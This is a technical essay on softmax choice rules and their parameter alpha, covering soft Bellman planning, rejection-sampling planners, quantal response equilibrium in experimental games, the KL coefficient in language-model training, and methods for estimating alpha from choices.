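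In *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi and Littman (2016) found this problem in a decision process with two states and two actions. With a discount of 0.98, the realistic valuation has two solutions over a range of alpha. At alpha = 16.55, they ran SARSA, a standard learning algorithm that updates its value estimates from the actions it actually takes. The estimates never settled, because random errors kept moving them between the two solutions.

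This happens because the average under softmax can change by more than the values it averages. Raising the value of the better action also raises its probability, which increases the average further. When a state leads back to itself, this extra increase can outweigh the discount. The maximum, the log-sum-exp and the log-mean-exp never change by more than the largest change in any action's value. With any of these and a discount below 1, each update brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so there is only one solution.

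Asadi and Littman recommend the log-mean-exp, which they call mellowmax, but use it differently from the KL-cost planner. They adjust alpha in each state until the agent's average utility equals the mellowmax value. For the choice between 1 and 0, the mellowmax value at alpha = 2 is 0.72, so alpha is lowered to 0.93, at which the agent takes the 1 72 per cent of the time. The agent's forecast is then accurate and unique, but the agent chooses less carefully than it would at the original alpha.

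### What a larger alpha guarantees

For a decision process with many states, the soft Bellman planner solves an equation that defines each state's value by the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = (1/alpha) × log(sum over actions a of exp(alpha × [r(s, a) + discount × average V(next state)]))

This is the soft Bellman equation, where r(s, a) is the immediate utility, or reward, of action a in state s. Pitis derives it from the axioms discussed earlier. The ordinary Bellman equation has a maximum in place of the log-sum-exp. The planner averages over next states before applying the exponential, so it does not favour gambles merely because their outcomes vary.

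Pitis shows that the soft Bellman planner's return never falls as alpha rises, if the discount is always below 1. Return means the average discounted sum of rewards, without the entropy bonus. The proof compares the policies the planner chooses at two values of alpha. Each maximises return plus entropy/alpha. If the high-alpha policy had the lower return, it could be the best at high alpha only by having more entropy. But entropy counts for more at low alpha, so that policy would also beat the low-alpha policy there, which contradicts the planner's choice.

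The confident planner has no such guarantee. Suppose an agent can stop for 0.5 or continue to a menu with one option worth 1 and 999 worth 0. At alpha = 0 the confident planner continues half the time and obtains 0.25 on average. At alpha = 3 it continues 82 per cent of the time because it expects to choose the option worth 1, but it then chooses that option only 2 per cent of the time, and its average falls to 0.11. The soft Bellman planner's average rises over the same range, but only from 0.0015 to 0.02, because the large menu leads it to continue even more often. The realistic planner obtains 0.41 at alpha = 3, so a planner whose return rises with alpha can still do much worse than another.

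Pitis also gives a limit on the loss compared with the best policy:

loss ≤ log(number of actions) / (alpha × (1 − discount))

The best deterministic policy has no entropy, so its return cannot exceed the soft Bellman policy's return plus that policy's discounted entropy divided by alpha. Entropy is at most log(number of actions) per step, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − discount). With ten actions and a discount of 0.9, the soft policy therefore loses at most about 23/alpha in return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so this limit is uninformative until alpha exceeds about 2.3. For the limit to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, alpha must be at least about 230.

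Both results assume that every discount is below 1. Some actions, such as investments, may amplify the value of what comes later, and Pitis represents them with a discount above 1. The soft Bellman equation may then have no finite solution. In his example, a safe action has a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while a risky one has a reward of −25 and doubles it. After either action, the agent faces the same choice again. Always choosing the safe action is best and has a value of 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

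A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, however, and the entropy bonus raises the value of the future that this action doubles. A finite value V must satisfy

1 = exp(−alpha × (V − 20)/2) + exp(alpha × (V − 25))

The two terms are the probabilities of the safe and the risky action. Raising V makes the safe action less likely and the risky one more likely. When alpha is below (1/5) × log(27/4), or about 0.38, the terms add up to more than 1 for every V, and repeated updating raises the estimated value without limit. At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action one time in three. Its average discount factor is then (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 2 = 1, so on average it no longer discounts the future.

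Pitis removes the threshold with a condition called horizon continuity, which requires that the far future eventually stop mattering under every policy. Together with a technical condition on the range of values that policies can produce, this ensures that the combined discount along any policy's path shrinks towards zero. The soft Bellman equation then has exactly one solution for every alpha above zero. The condition still allows amplifying actions. For example, an investment could double later value if it always led to a state where every action multiplies later value by 0.4 before the agent can invest again. But the condition excludes Pitis's own example, where an agent that always took the risky action would keep doubling the weight of the future, and it does not make such problems safe.

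### Trees with a different alpha at each node

So far one alpha has governed every choice, and chance has followed separate rules. Ortega and colleagues treat the agent's choices, chance and opponents in the same way by giving every node of a decision tree its own alpha. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, an earlier paper, states the rule for valuing a node:

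V(node) = (1/alpha) × log(sum over next steps x of Q(x) × exp(alpha × [r(x) + V(x)]))

Each node has its own alpha and prior Q, r(x) is the utility of taking step x, and V(x) is the value of the node that x leads to. If every node has the same alpha and a uniform Q, this is the KL-cost planner.

*Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (2012) shows that familiar ways of valuing a node are limits of this rule. An infinite alpha gives the maximum, which describes a perfectly rational agent. An alpha of zero gives the average under Q, which describes chance when Q holds the true probabilities. An alpha of minus infinity gives the minimum, which describes an opponent who always picks what is worst for the agent. A finite negative alpha describes an opponent who does this imperfectly. For a node that leads to a value of 1 or 0 with equal prior probability,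 the rule gives 0.83 at alpha = 4, 0.5 at zero and 0.17 at −4.

The formula divides by alpha, so it does not apply when alpha is zero. A planner that computes values can use the average at chance nodes, but a planner that samples needs another way to produce that average.

### Rejection sampling in a tree

A planner could calculate every node's value, working backwards from the end of the tree, and then sample a path. It could also adjust the utilities to convert the tree to a single alpha, and then sample as in a one-step problem. Ortega and colleagues offer a third method, recursive rejection sampling, which never calculates a node's value.

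When every node has the same positive alpha, the planner starts at the root and draws each step from the prior of the node it has reached. At the end of the path, it adds up the utilities and accepts the path with probability exp(alpha × (total utility − U*)), where U* is at least as high as the best possible total. If it rejects the path, it starts again from the root. In the stop-or-continue example with uniform priors and U* = 1, it accepts 37 per cent of the paths that stop and 57 per cent of those that continue. It therefore continues with probability 0.57/(0.57 + 0.37), or 0.61, as the KL-cost planner should.

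Different alphas require one more step. Let V be a later node's value, including any utility collected on the way there. A trial at that node succeeds with probability

p = exp(alpha of child × (V − U*))

where the child is the later node and the parent is the node before it. The parent needs to accept with probability exp(alpha of parent × (V − U*)), which equals

p^(alpha of parent / alpha of child)

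If the ratio is 3, the planner accepts only after three successful trials in a row at the child. Ratios that are not whole numbers require a Bernoulli factory. For a ratio between 0 and 1, the planner can repeat trials and accept as soon as one succeeds. After the k-th failure, it gives up with probability ratio/k and otherwise tries again. If one alpha is positive and the other negative, the ratio is negative and p^ratio exceeds 1, so repeating trials in this way cannot produce it.

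Ortega and colleagues put the child's alpha on top of the ratio in one equation, the text around it and a diagram, but their derivation and pseudocode correctly put the parent's on top. Suppose the first choice in the example still has alpha = 2 but the later one has alpha = 4. A trial at the later choice succeeds with probability 0.51, and using the correct ratio of 1/2 as the exponent gives an acceptance probability of 0.71. The agent then continues with probability 0.66, more than before, because it will choose more carefully later. The inverted ratio of 2 gives an acceptance probability of 0.26 and a probability of continuing of 0.41, which wrongly makes the agent less likely to continue when its later choice is more careful.

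This method is inefficient at chance nodes. As a chance node's alpha approaches zero, each trial there becomes almost certain to succeed, but the number of successes the parent requires grows without limit. For example, if an even gamble between 0 and 1 sits below a choice with alpha = 2, and the chance node's alpha is 0.01, the planner needs 200 successes in a row. It stops at the first failure, so it simulates about 127 outcomes on average. At 0.001 it needs 2,000 successes and simulates about 1,260 outcomes, yet the acceptance probability only moves from 0.3688 to 0.3680. The exact value is 0.3679. The Poisson method reaches the exact value with an average of 1.3 simulations, because it skips the many trials that would succeed whatever the outcome.

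The number of samples needed also grows quickly with depth. Suppose a path consists of several independent choices between options with utilities 1 and 0, all with alpha = 2 and a uniform prior, and the planner accepts or rejects the whole path at the end. Each choice multiplies the acceptance probability by 0.57, so the planner must sample about 290 paths on average for ten choices and 83,000 for twenty. That is still fewer than the total number of possible paths, which is 1,024 for ten choices and about a million for twenty. But a planner that accepted or rejected an option at each step would need only about 18 samples on average for ten choices and 35 for twenty.

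The planner can settle choices one at a time here only because no choice affects the later ones. When an early choice affects what is available later, the planner has to look ahead to value it, which takes more computation, and unequal alphas can add even more. If alpha halves at each level down the tree, every node needs two successes from the node below it, so accepting a path with ten such steps requires 1,024 successes at the bottom. Chance nodes multiply the computation in the same way. A path with two chance nodes, each with an alpha of 0.01, can require more than ten thousand simulations, because every simulated outcome of the first may require a full set of simulations of the second.

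## Games in which every player chooses by softmax

An opponent's only goal in a decision tree is to help or hinder the agent. Most other people have utilities of their own, and they and the agent try to anticipate each other. The expected utility of the agent's action then depends on how the others are likely to choose, which depends on what they expect the agent to do.

Standard game theory resolves this circle with the Nash equilibrium, in which each player does as well as possible given what the others do. In some games the only Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the correct expectations and dropped the perfect choices. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses with noise, favouring better actions, and correctly expects the others' noisy choices. The logit version uses the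 softmax rule with a uniform prior:

P(a) = exp(alpha × EU(a given the others' probabilities)) / Z

Every player has an equation like this, and each player's probabilities appear in the others' equations. An equilibrium is a fixed point, a set of probabilities that satisfies all the equations at once. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that at least one always exists. When alpha is 0, everyone chooses uniformly at random. As alpha grows without bound, the equilibria approach Nash equilibria, and in almost every game the path of equilibria that starts at alpha = 0 leads to a single Nash equilibrium.

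### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

Jack Ochs published an experiment in 1995 on a game for which the two theories make different predictions. Row and Column each choose heads or tails. Row wins if the choices match and Column wins if they differ, but Row's prize is four times as large for matching on heads as on tails. In McKelvey and Palfrey's conversion to 1982 US cents, Row receives 1.11 for matching on heads and 0.28 for matching on tails, and Column receives 1.11 for any mismatch.

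Let p be the probability that Row plays heads and q the probability that Column does. The advantage of heads over tails is

- for Row, 1.39 × q − 0.28
- for Column, 1.11 × (1 − 2p)

In a Nash equilibrium both must be zero, because a player with a better action would always take it and the other could exploit that. So p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. Since p depends only on Column's prizes, Row's large prize for heads does not affect Row's own choices. It affects Column's choices, because Column must avoid heads often enough to make Row indifferent.

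Under the softmax rule, each probability is 1/(1 + exp(−alpha × advantage)). The table shows the solutions.

| alpha | Row plays heads (p) | Column plays heads (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| infinite (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Row now responds to the large prize by playing heads more often, because heads would be worth four times as much to Row as tails if both players chose evenly. Column then has a reason to favour tails, which reduces Row's advantage from heads but cannot remove it. If Row had no advantage from heads, Row would choose evenly, and Column would have no reason to favour tails. Row's probability of heads peaks at about 0.62 near alpha = 2.5, then falls back towards one half as Column responds more sharply and Row has little to gain from heads. If Row's two prizes were equal, both players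 would choose evenly at every alpha.

Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, a tutorial with working code, recommends finding the equilibrium by following the path of solutions from alpha = 0. Turocy warns against guessing q, computing Row's response, computing Column's response to that, and repeating. In this game, that process stops converging when alpha is above about 2.5, because the responses overshoot and the choice probabilities cycle around the equilibrium.

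### What Ochs's subjects did

The subjects played for 52 periods. Turocy repeats McKelvey and Palfrey's analysis, fitting a separate alpha to each block of periods. Each alpha is the value that makes the observed choices in that block most probable.

| Periods | Row heads, observed | Column heads, observed | Fitted alpha | Row heads, fitted | Column heads, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
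| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

(Turocy could not reproduce the log-likelihood that McKelvey and Palfrey reported for the first block, −1,747 against his −2,796. The two figures agree if the block contained 1,280 plays instead of the 2,048 he assumed. The fitted alpha is the same either way.)

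Over the first 48 periods, the subjects in Row's position favoured heads, which softmax equilibrium predicts and Nash equilibrium does not. Softmax equilibrium with one alpha for both players fits the third block almost exactly, but it fits Row's choices poorly in the first block because the two sides' implied alphas were far apart. Given how the other side was actually playing, Row's choices in that block imply an alpha of about 0.5 and Column's an alpha of about 9. By the third block the values are 3.1 and 3.4, so a single alpha describes these subjects well only after they have had some practice.

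The infinite value in the last block probably does not show that the subjects had learned to play the Nash equilibrium. Both sides chose their worse action more often, which no positive alpha can produce. Heads was better for Row, who played it less than half the time, and slightly better for Column, who played it 28.5 per cent of the time. Turocy's second estimation method, which takes expected utilities from the observed frequencies instead of solving for the equilibrium, gives an alpha of 0 for the same block. Four periods may be too few for a reliable estimate.

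Fitted values of alpha also vary between games. McKelvey and Palfrey obtained about 1.3 for Barry O'Neill's four-action game and about 0.25 for Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel's five-action game, with utilities again in 1982 cents. Prize size does not explain the difference. The gap between winning and losing was 9.1 cents in O'Neill's game and 11.4 cents in the other, so alpha multiplied by that gap is about 12 in the first and 3 in the second.

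### Games with several equilibria

In a coordination game, the players' errors can reinforce each other. Suppose two partners each choose high or low effort. High effort costs an extra 0.4 and brings an extra 1 if the other partner also chooses it, but nothing otherwise. If the other partner chooses high effort with probability p, the advantage of high effort is p − 0.4. In one Nash equilibrium both work hard, and in another neither does. (A third has p = 0.4.)

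At alpha = 0 each partner works hard half the time, which makes high effort slightly better. As alpha rises, p climbs to 0.73 at alpha = 3 and 0.94 at alpha = 5, so the path leads to the equilibrium where both work hard. Two other softmax equilibria appear once alpha exceeds about 6.9. One of them approaches the low-effort outcome as alpha grows, but the path from alpha = 0 never meets it. If the extra cost of high effort were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the path would lead to low effort. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) write in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that, with a cost of 0.4, a sufficiently low alpha leaves only one equilibrium, with p below one half. That is right for their three-player game, where high effort is rewarded only if both other players also work hard, but with two players the remaining equilibrium is above one half.

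### Can the theory fit anything?

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, question how much evidence a good fit provides for the theory. They use its random-utility form, which adds errors to the expected utilities. The softmax rule requires independent Gumbel errors, but McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition requires only that the errors average zero. Haile and colleagues prove that under the general definition, for any single game and any observed frequencies that give every action a positive probability, some distribution of errors reproduces those frequencies.

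To illustrate their construction with two actions, suppose that nine times in ten a player chooses an action worth 0 over one worth 1. Let the better action's error be uniform between −10 and 10. Let the worse action's error be 2 higher, or 18 lower when adding 2 would take it above 10. The worse action's error is then also uniform between −10 and 10, so the errors don't obviously favor either action. But nine times in ten the worse action's error is 2 higher, which outweighs the difference in utility, so the player takes the worse action. In a game, the observed frequencies determine every expected utility, so the same construction works for each player.

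These errors are identically distributed but depend on each other. Haile and colleagues also construct errors that are independent but not identically distributed. The proof fails only if the errors must be both independent and identically distributed.

Nearly every application does assume both, as Haile and colleagues acknowledge, and usually assumes softmax as well. Their result therefore leaves the logit version falsifiable, but it means that any test in a single game depends entirely on the assumptions about errors. Even the logit version sometimes rules out very little. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is always better, any rate of cooperation below one half can be fitted by choosing a suitable alpha. In a three-action game from McKelvey and Palfrey's paper, one action has almost no probability once alpha is moderately large, and the equilibria allow nearly any division between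 the other two that favours the better one. Haile and colleagues sensibly recommend that researchers show which outcomes their model could not have fitted.

### Restricting the errors

In Ochs's game, most outcomes are impossible if each player's errors are independent and identically distributed. Such errors make the better action more likely, whatever their distribution. If Row played heads half the time or less, Column would play heads at least half the time, which would make heads better for Row and contradict the assumption. So Row's probability of heads, p, must exceed 0.5, and by similar reasoning Column's probability of heads, q, must lie between 0.2 and 0.5. These limits allow 15 per cent of the combinations of p and q, even if the two players have different error distributions. The first three blocks of data fall inside this region and the last falls outside. With softmax and one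 alpha for both players, the region shrinks to a curve.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, put the restrictions on the choice rule itself. Every action must have a positive probability, the probabilities must change smoothly with expected utility, an action must become more likely when its expected utility rises, and better actions must be more likely than worse ones. The last condition can be tested in a single game, but testing the third requires comparing behaviour across games. Haile and colleagues note that the random-utility model implies the third condition only if the errors stay the same when the payoffs change.

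### Holding alpha fixed across games

A more demanding test uses one alpha for several games. Goeree and colleagues describe a volunteer's dilemma experiment in which everyone in a group gets 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people in larger groups volunteer so much less that the chance of no volunteer rises from 12.5 per cent with three people to 22 per cent with twelve. Volunteering never lowers a player's expected payoff by more than 0.2, so under softmax with a fixed alpha, the probability of volunteering stays above a minimum however large the group is. At alpha = 11, roughly the value that Goeree and colleagues' curve implies, the chance of no volunteer falls from 12.5 per cent with three people to 7 per cent with twelve. In the laboratory, it also fell steadily as groups grew from three to twelve.

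A pricing experiment by Capra and colleagues is a stricter test, because its alpha came from an earlier experiment on a different game. Two firms each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit, and the other must match that price and sells a fraction of a unit. Undercutting always pays, so in Nash equilibrium both charge 60, whatever the fraction is. When the fraction was 0.2, prices averaged about 69, compared with a softmax equilibrium prediction of 78. When it was 0.8, they averaged 121, compared with a prediction of 128. Random errors alone would pull prices towards the middle of the range, at 110. The prediction of 128 is higher because each firm's high prices make it less costly for the other to charge a high price.

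Other comparisons have produced poor results. Haile and colleagues report that most studies estimate a new alpha for every treatment. They also report that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally tested a fixed distribution of errors in auctions and rejected it, and that Camerer, Ho and Chong found that one distribution predicted poorly across the games they examined. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber needed different alphas for the two players in games like Ochs's.

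The centipede game shows how softmax can fit poorly when the stakes change. Two players move in turn, and each can either take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles the pot. McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects took 7 per cent of the time at the first of four stages, then 38, 64 and 75 per cent at the next three. In the equilibrium for games with successive moves, each player expects everyone's later choices to be noisy, as the realistic planner did. At the final stage taking pays 320 cents and passing pays 160, so a take rate of 75 per cent implies an alpha of about 0.007, with utility in cents. With that alpha, the softmax equilibrium predicts that 34 per cent of players take at the first stage, nearly five times the observed rate. Goeree and colleagues instead use the power rule, under which choice probabilities stay the same when every payoff doubles. Its fitted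 rates of 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent rise at each stage, as the observed rates do, but the third is well below the observed 64 per cent.

These results support the direction of the softmax equilibrium's predictions more than they support any particular value of alpha. The same value can apply to related games with similar stakes, but there is little reason to expect it to apply to every game.

### Equilibrium without alpha

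Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis proposed M equilibrium in 2018. It drops alpha, the exponential formula and the requirement that beliefs be correct. It requires only that players choose actions with higher expected utility under their own beliefs more often, and that those beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the other players' actual choices would.

The theory predicts a region of possible choices instead of a point. In Ochs's game, this is the region that independent and identically distributed errors allow, with p above 0.5 and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Row must believe that Column plays heads more than 20 per cent of the time, and Column must believe that Row plays heads more than half the time, but neither has to know the true frequency. The theory is therefore easy to test without estimating anything, but it cannot predict how far Row's choices will move when the prize for heads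 increases.

### Planners that simulate the other players

A planner can also predict the other players by simulating them. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman have written programs that do this for coordination problems. In their example, Alice and Bob want to meet but cannot communicate. Alice's program contains a program for Bob, which contains a simpler program for Alice, and so on down to a level at which someone just follows habit. Each level keeps only the runs in which the two meet.

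A softmax version can use the Poisson method. Suppose meeting is worth 1 to Alice and Bob and missing each other is worth 0, alpha is 4, and each goes to the first bar 55 per cent of the time by habit. Alice accepts a proposed bar only if every simulated Bob is there. Each simulated Bob runs the same loop with a simulated Alice one level down.

| Levels of reasoning | Probability of the first bar | Average number of simulated habits |
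|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 135 |
| 3 | 0.93 | about 1,050 |
| 4 | 0.97 | about 5,900 |

With more levels of reasoning, the slight habit in favour of the first bar grows until the probability of choosing it approaches 0.98, which is a softmax equilibrium with the habits as the prior. In another equilibrium both planners nearly always choose the second bar, but they never reach it from these habits. Adding levels does not always make the probabilities converge. In Ochs's game with alpha above about 2.5, they would keep changing from one level to the next, just as they did with repeated responses.

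The computation multiplies because a rejection in the outer loop discards all the work inside it. At the first level, Alice needs about 12 simulations of Bob's habit per decision. At the second, she needs about 11 simulations of Bob, each of which takes 12 simulations of her own habit. The multiplier falls at later levels only because Alice and Bob become more likely to meet. A planner can avoid the multiplication by calculating each level's probabilities once, from the bottom up, and storing them. This is trivial for two bars, but with many actions the planner has to store an estimate from a limited sample, so its choices are no longer exact.

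*Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents* (Xu, Pushp and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner for groups of robots that avoids nesting. Each robot in turn samples possible paths, weights them by exp(alpha × utility) and averages them while the others' plans stay fixed. The robots repeat this for ten rounds, so the computation grows with the number of rounds instead of multiplying at every level. In simulations, drones had to swap places with the ones opposite, and every drone knew the others' alphas. A drone with a lower alpha than the rest detoured above them, while one with a higher alpha flew almost straight and the others gave way. However, if the good paths pass an obstacle on both the left and the right, their average may run straight into it, whereas a planner that samples one of the paths would go around.

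## How to choose or estimate alpha

A designer has to choose alpha for a planner, and an observer has to estimate it for other people. In both cases, alpha's value depends on how they measure utility.

### Alpha and the unit of utility

Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.3, and picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. The odds of picking the better option are then four to one. With a uniform prior, these odds equal exp(alpha × 0.3) under the softmax rule, so alpha is log(4)/0.3, or about 4.6. If utility is measured in units a hundredth the size, the difference becomes 30 and alpha becomes about 0.046, although the choices are the same.

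Choices therefore determine only the product of alpha and the utility gap, which is 1.39 here. Expected utility theory doesn't supply a scale either, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves all preferences between gambles unchanged. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right alpha is meaningless until someone sets the scale. One can set it by measuring utility in money, or by giving the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.

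It also helps to report alpha as a utility difference, because readers can compare that directly with the stakes. With two options, a person picks the better one 75 per cent of the time when the gap in expected utility is log(3)/alpha, which is 0.24 in the example.

The same caution applies to alphas from different tasks. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated experts with alpha = 3 for landing a spacecraft and alpha = 5 for driving on a motorway. The lander loses 100 points for a crash, while the driver earns at most 30 in a whole drive, so the driver's higher alpha is not evidence that it chooses more carefully.

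### The KL coefficient in language-model training

When developers train a language model with a KL penalty, they maximise its average score from a reward model minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from a reference model. This is the free-energy objective with the reference model as the prior Q, so the coefficient is 1/alpha. (Some papers write the coefficient as beta, the letter that others use for alpha itself, so a large beta can mean a strong pull towards the reference or a weak one.)

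With a coefficient of 0.1, alpha is 10. If one reply scores 0.5 higher than another, training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing it over the other by exp(5), or about 148. Doubling both the scores and the coefficient gives the same result. Pitis points out that developers who tune the score scale and the coefficient separately are therefore searching over two numbers when only their ratio matters.

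The score scale also depends on how consistent the human judgements were. Developers commonly train reward models on comparisons with alpha fixed at 1, so noise in the judgements changes the scores rather than alpha. If people choose one reply over another 80 per cent of the time, the reward model learns a score gap of 1.39. If people with the same tastes but less time choose it only 60 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.41. With a coefficient of 0.1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the preferred reply by about a million and the second by 58. A developer who keeps the old coefficient when collecting new comparisons may therefore get a very different model.

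### Setting alpha for a planner

For a rejection-sampling planner, the designer can work back to alpha from a limit on computation. The cost formula gives log E[N] = alpha × U* − log Z, and its rate of change is

d(log E[N])/d(alpha) = U* − average utility

When U* equals the best expected utility, the right side is the average shortfall. The commuter's average shortfall at alpha = 5 is 0.064, so raising alpha to 6 adds about 6 per cent to the expected number of proposals. The expected number never falls as alpha rises, so the designer can find the right alpha by trial, raising it when the number is under budget and lowering it when the number is over.

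A simpler formula works for many large problems. Suppose that, for small s, the fraction of actions within s of the best is about c × s^k, where k is a whole number. At high alpha,

average shortfall ≈ k/alpha

E[N] ≈ alpha^k / (c × k!)

In the million-policy problem, k is 1 and c is one half. If the designer can tolerate an average shortfall of 0.02, alpha should be 50, and the planner needs about 100 proposals on average. An average of 500 proposals allows an alpha of 250 and a shortfall of 0.004. If the planner must instead stay within 500 proposals 99 per cent of the time, the average can be only about 109, which limits alpha to about 54.

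The number k grows with the number of things that must all go right. For a plan with ten independent parts, each losing a random amount between 0 and 1, k is 10. A shortfall of 0.02 then requires alpha = 500 and about 10^27 proposals. No planner can evaluate that many, so it should choose the parts separately.

If each proposal reduces utility by a known amount, the designer can calculate the best alpha instead of picking a budget. Suppose each proposal loses 0.00005 in the million-policy problem. The total loss is 1/alpha from imperfect choices plus 0.0001 × alpha from searching, which is smallest at alpha = 100, where each part is 0.01. Here alpha follows from the utility lost per proposal, whereas Ortega and colleagues start with alpha as the exchange rate between utility and information.

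#### When the best utility is unknown

These calculations need U*, which the planner may not know. A planner that faces many similar decisions can estimate it from a trial batch:

1. Draw a batch of actions from Q and record their expected utilities.
2. Set U* to the highest utility in the batch plus the gap between the highest and the second highest.
3. For a given alpha, estimate E[N] as exp(alpha × U*) divided by the batch average of exp(alpha × utility).
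4. Use the largest alpha for which this estimate fits the budget, but keep alpha well below 1 divided by the gap in step 2.
5. If a later proposal has a utility above U*, raise U* before the next decision.

In the million-policy problem, the best of 1,000 trial policies typically has a utility of about 0.998 and the second best about 0.996, so the estimate of U* is about 1.000. A budget of 100 proposals per decision then gives an alpha of about 50.

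The gap in step 2 roughly measures how wrong U* may be. If U* is 0.002 too high, a planner with alpha = 50 needs about 10 per cent more proposals. If U* is 0.002 too low, the planner treats the few policies above it as equally good, which hardly changes its choices. The same errors would matter a great deal at alpha = 5,000, which is the reason for the limit in step 4. The method can fail if excellent actions are so rare that the batch contains none. It is also wasteful for a single decision, since the planner could simply take the best action in the batch.

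#### When the budget is unknown

Ortega and colleagues consider an agent that runs out of resources at a time it cannot predict and has to act on whatever answer it has. To an outside observer, the agent seems to have maximised utility minus a penalty for deliberation, though it didn't know the penalty in advance.

A planner in this position can start with a small alpha, search until it accepts an action, then double alpha and search again, keeping the latest accepted action ready to use. In the million-policy problem, the expected number of proposals is roughly proportional to alpha, so the whole series of searches takes about twice as many proposals as the last search alone.

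### Estimating alpha from choices

An observer who knows the utilities can estimate alpha by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the sum, over all the choices, of

alpha × EU(chosen action) − log Z

with a uniform prior over actions. The derivative of this sum with respect to alpha is the total utility of the chosen actions minus the total that the rule predicts. At the best estimate the derivative is zero, so the predicted average utility equals the observed one. There is only one such alpha, because the predicted average rises with alpha whenever the options differ in utility.

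The hundred commuters who took the train 72 times, the motorway 27 times and the back road once had an average utility of 0.938. The softmax rule predicts this average at alpha = 5.1. The standard error, a measure of the likely error in the estimate, is about

1 / square root of (number of choices × variance of utility)

or 0.8 here. High alphas are harder to estimate because the choices vary less. At alpha = 20, a hundred choices among the same routes would leave a standard error of 3.8.

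If someone picks the best option every time, the maximum-likelihood estimate of alpha is infinite, even after only one choice. An observer can avoid this by using a prior over alpha. Suppose the prior is exponential with a mean of 10, so that very high values are unlikely. After ten correct choices in a row, each with a utility gap of 0.3, the most probable alpha is about 11.

Habit can also distort the estimate. Someone who takes the better option 80 per cent of the time might have alpha = 4.6 and no habits, or alpha = 0 and a habit, represented by the prior, that favours that option by four to one. The observer can separate the two by varying the utility gap, because the log odds of choosing the better option rise by alpha for each extra unit of gap, and the log odds at a gap of zero come from the prior.

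#### When the utilities are unknown too

Usually an observer wants to learn what a person values and doesn't know the utilities in advance. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each choice as evidence about the utilities and apply Bayes' rule:

P(utilities given choice) is proportional to P(choice given utilities and alpha) × P(utilities)

An observer who doesn't know alpha can hold beliefs about both alpha and the utilities, and update them together. But choices between two options depend only on alpha times the utility gap. If someone picks the better option 80 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.3 with alpha = 4.6 fits as well as a gap of 1.39 with alpha = 1. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish these, so which one the observer favours depends on their initial beliefs.

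With joint inference, we can still compare the alphas of people who share the same utilities. If one person picks the better of two options 80 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the first person's alpha is 3.4 times the second's, whatever the unit of utility. If their utilities might differ, the second person may just care less about the difference between the options.

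Imperfect choices reveal how large the differences in utility are. Someone with an infinite alpha takes the better option every time, whether it is better by 0.01 or by 10. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves a related result about people who are still learning what they like. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, for instance by copying the learner's last action, but no method can guarantee accurate estimates of how good the other actions are. If the learner instead follows the softmax rule with a known alpha, and its own estimates of the utilities become accurate quickly enough, the observer can recover the utilities from how often the learner takes each action. The observer must also know what the utilities add up to, because the choice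 probabilities depend only on the differences between utilities.

#### Calibration with known utilities

An observer can avoid the scale problem by first giving the person a task with stated utilities. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, did this for robots that learn a person's goals. They gave the person an artificial scoring rule, asked for choices that would score well under it, and fitted alpha to those choices. They then used that alpha to interpret choices that reflected an unknown goal.

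The calibration used four scoring rules with five responses each, or twenty responses in total. If each response were a choice between two options whose expected utilities differ by 0.3, and the true alpha were 4.6, the standard error of the estimate would be roughly 1.9. A gap near 0.5 would reduce the error somewhat, but an observer would learn little from very large gaps because the person would almost never make a mistake.

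Calibration also assumes that people choose as carefully under an invented scoring rule as they do for themselves. They might be more careful because the rule is explicit, or less careful because they have no stake in the outcome. The artificial scores must also use the same scale as the utilities that the observer later infers. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this procedure for its simplicity, and suggest averaging over the possible utilities instead in practice.

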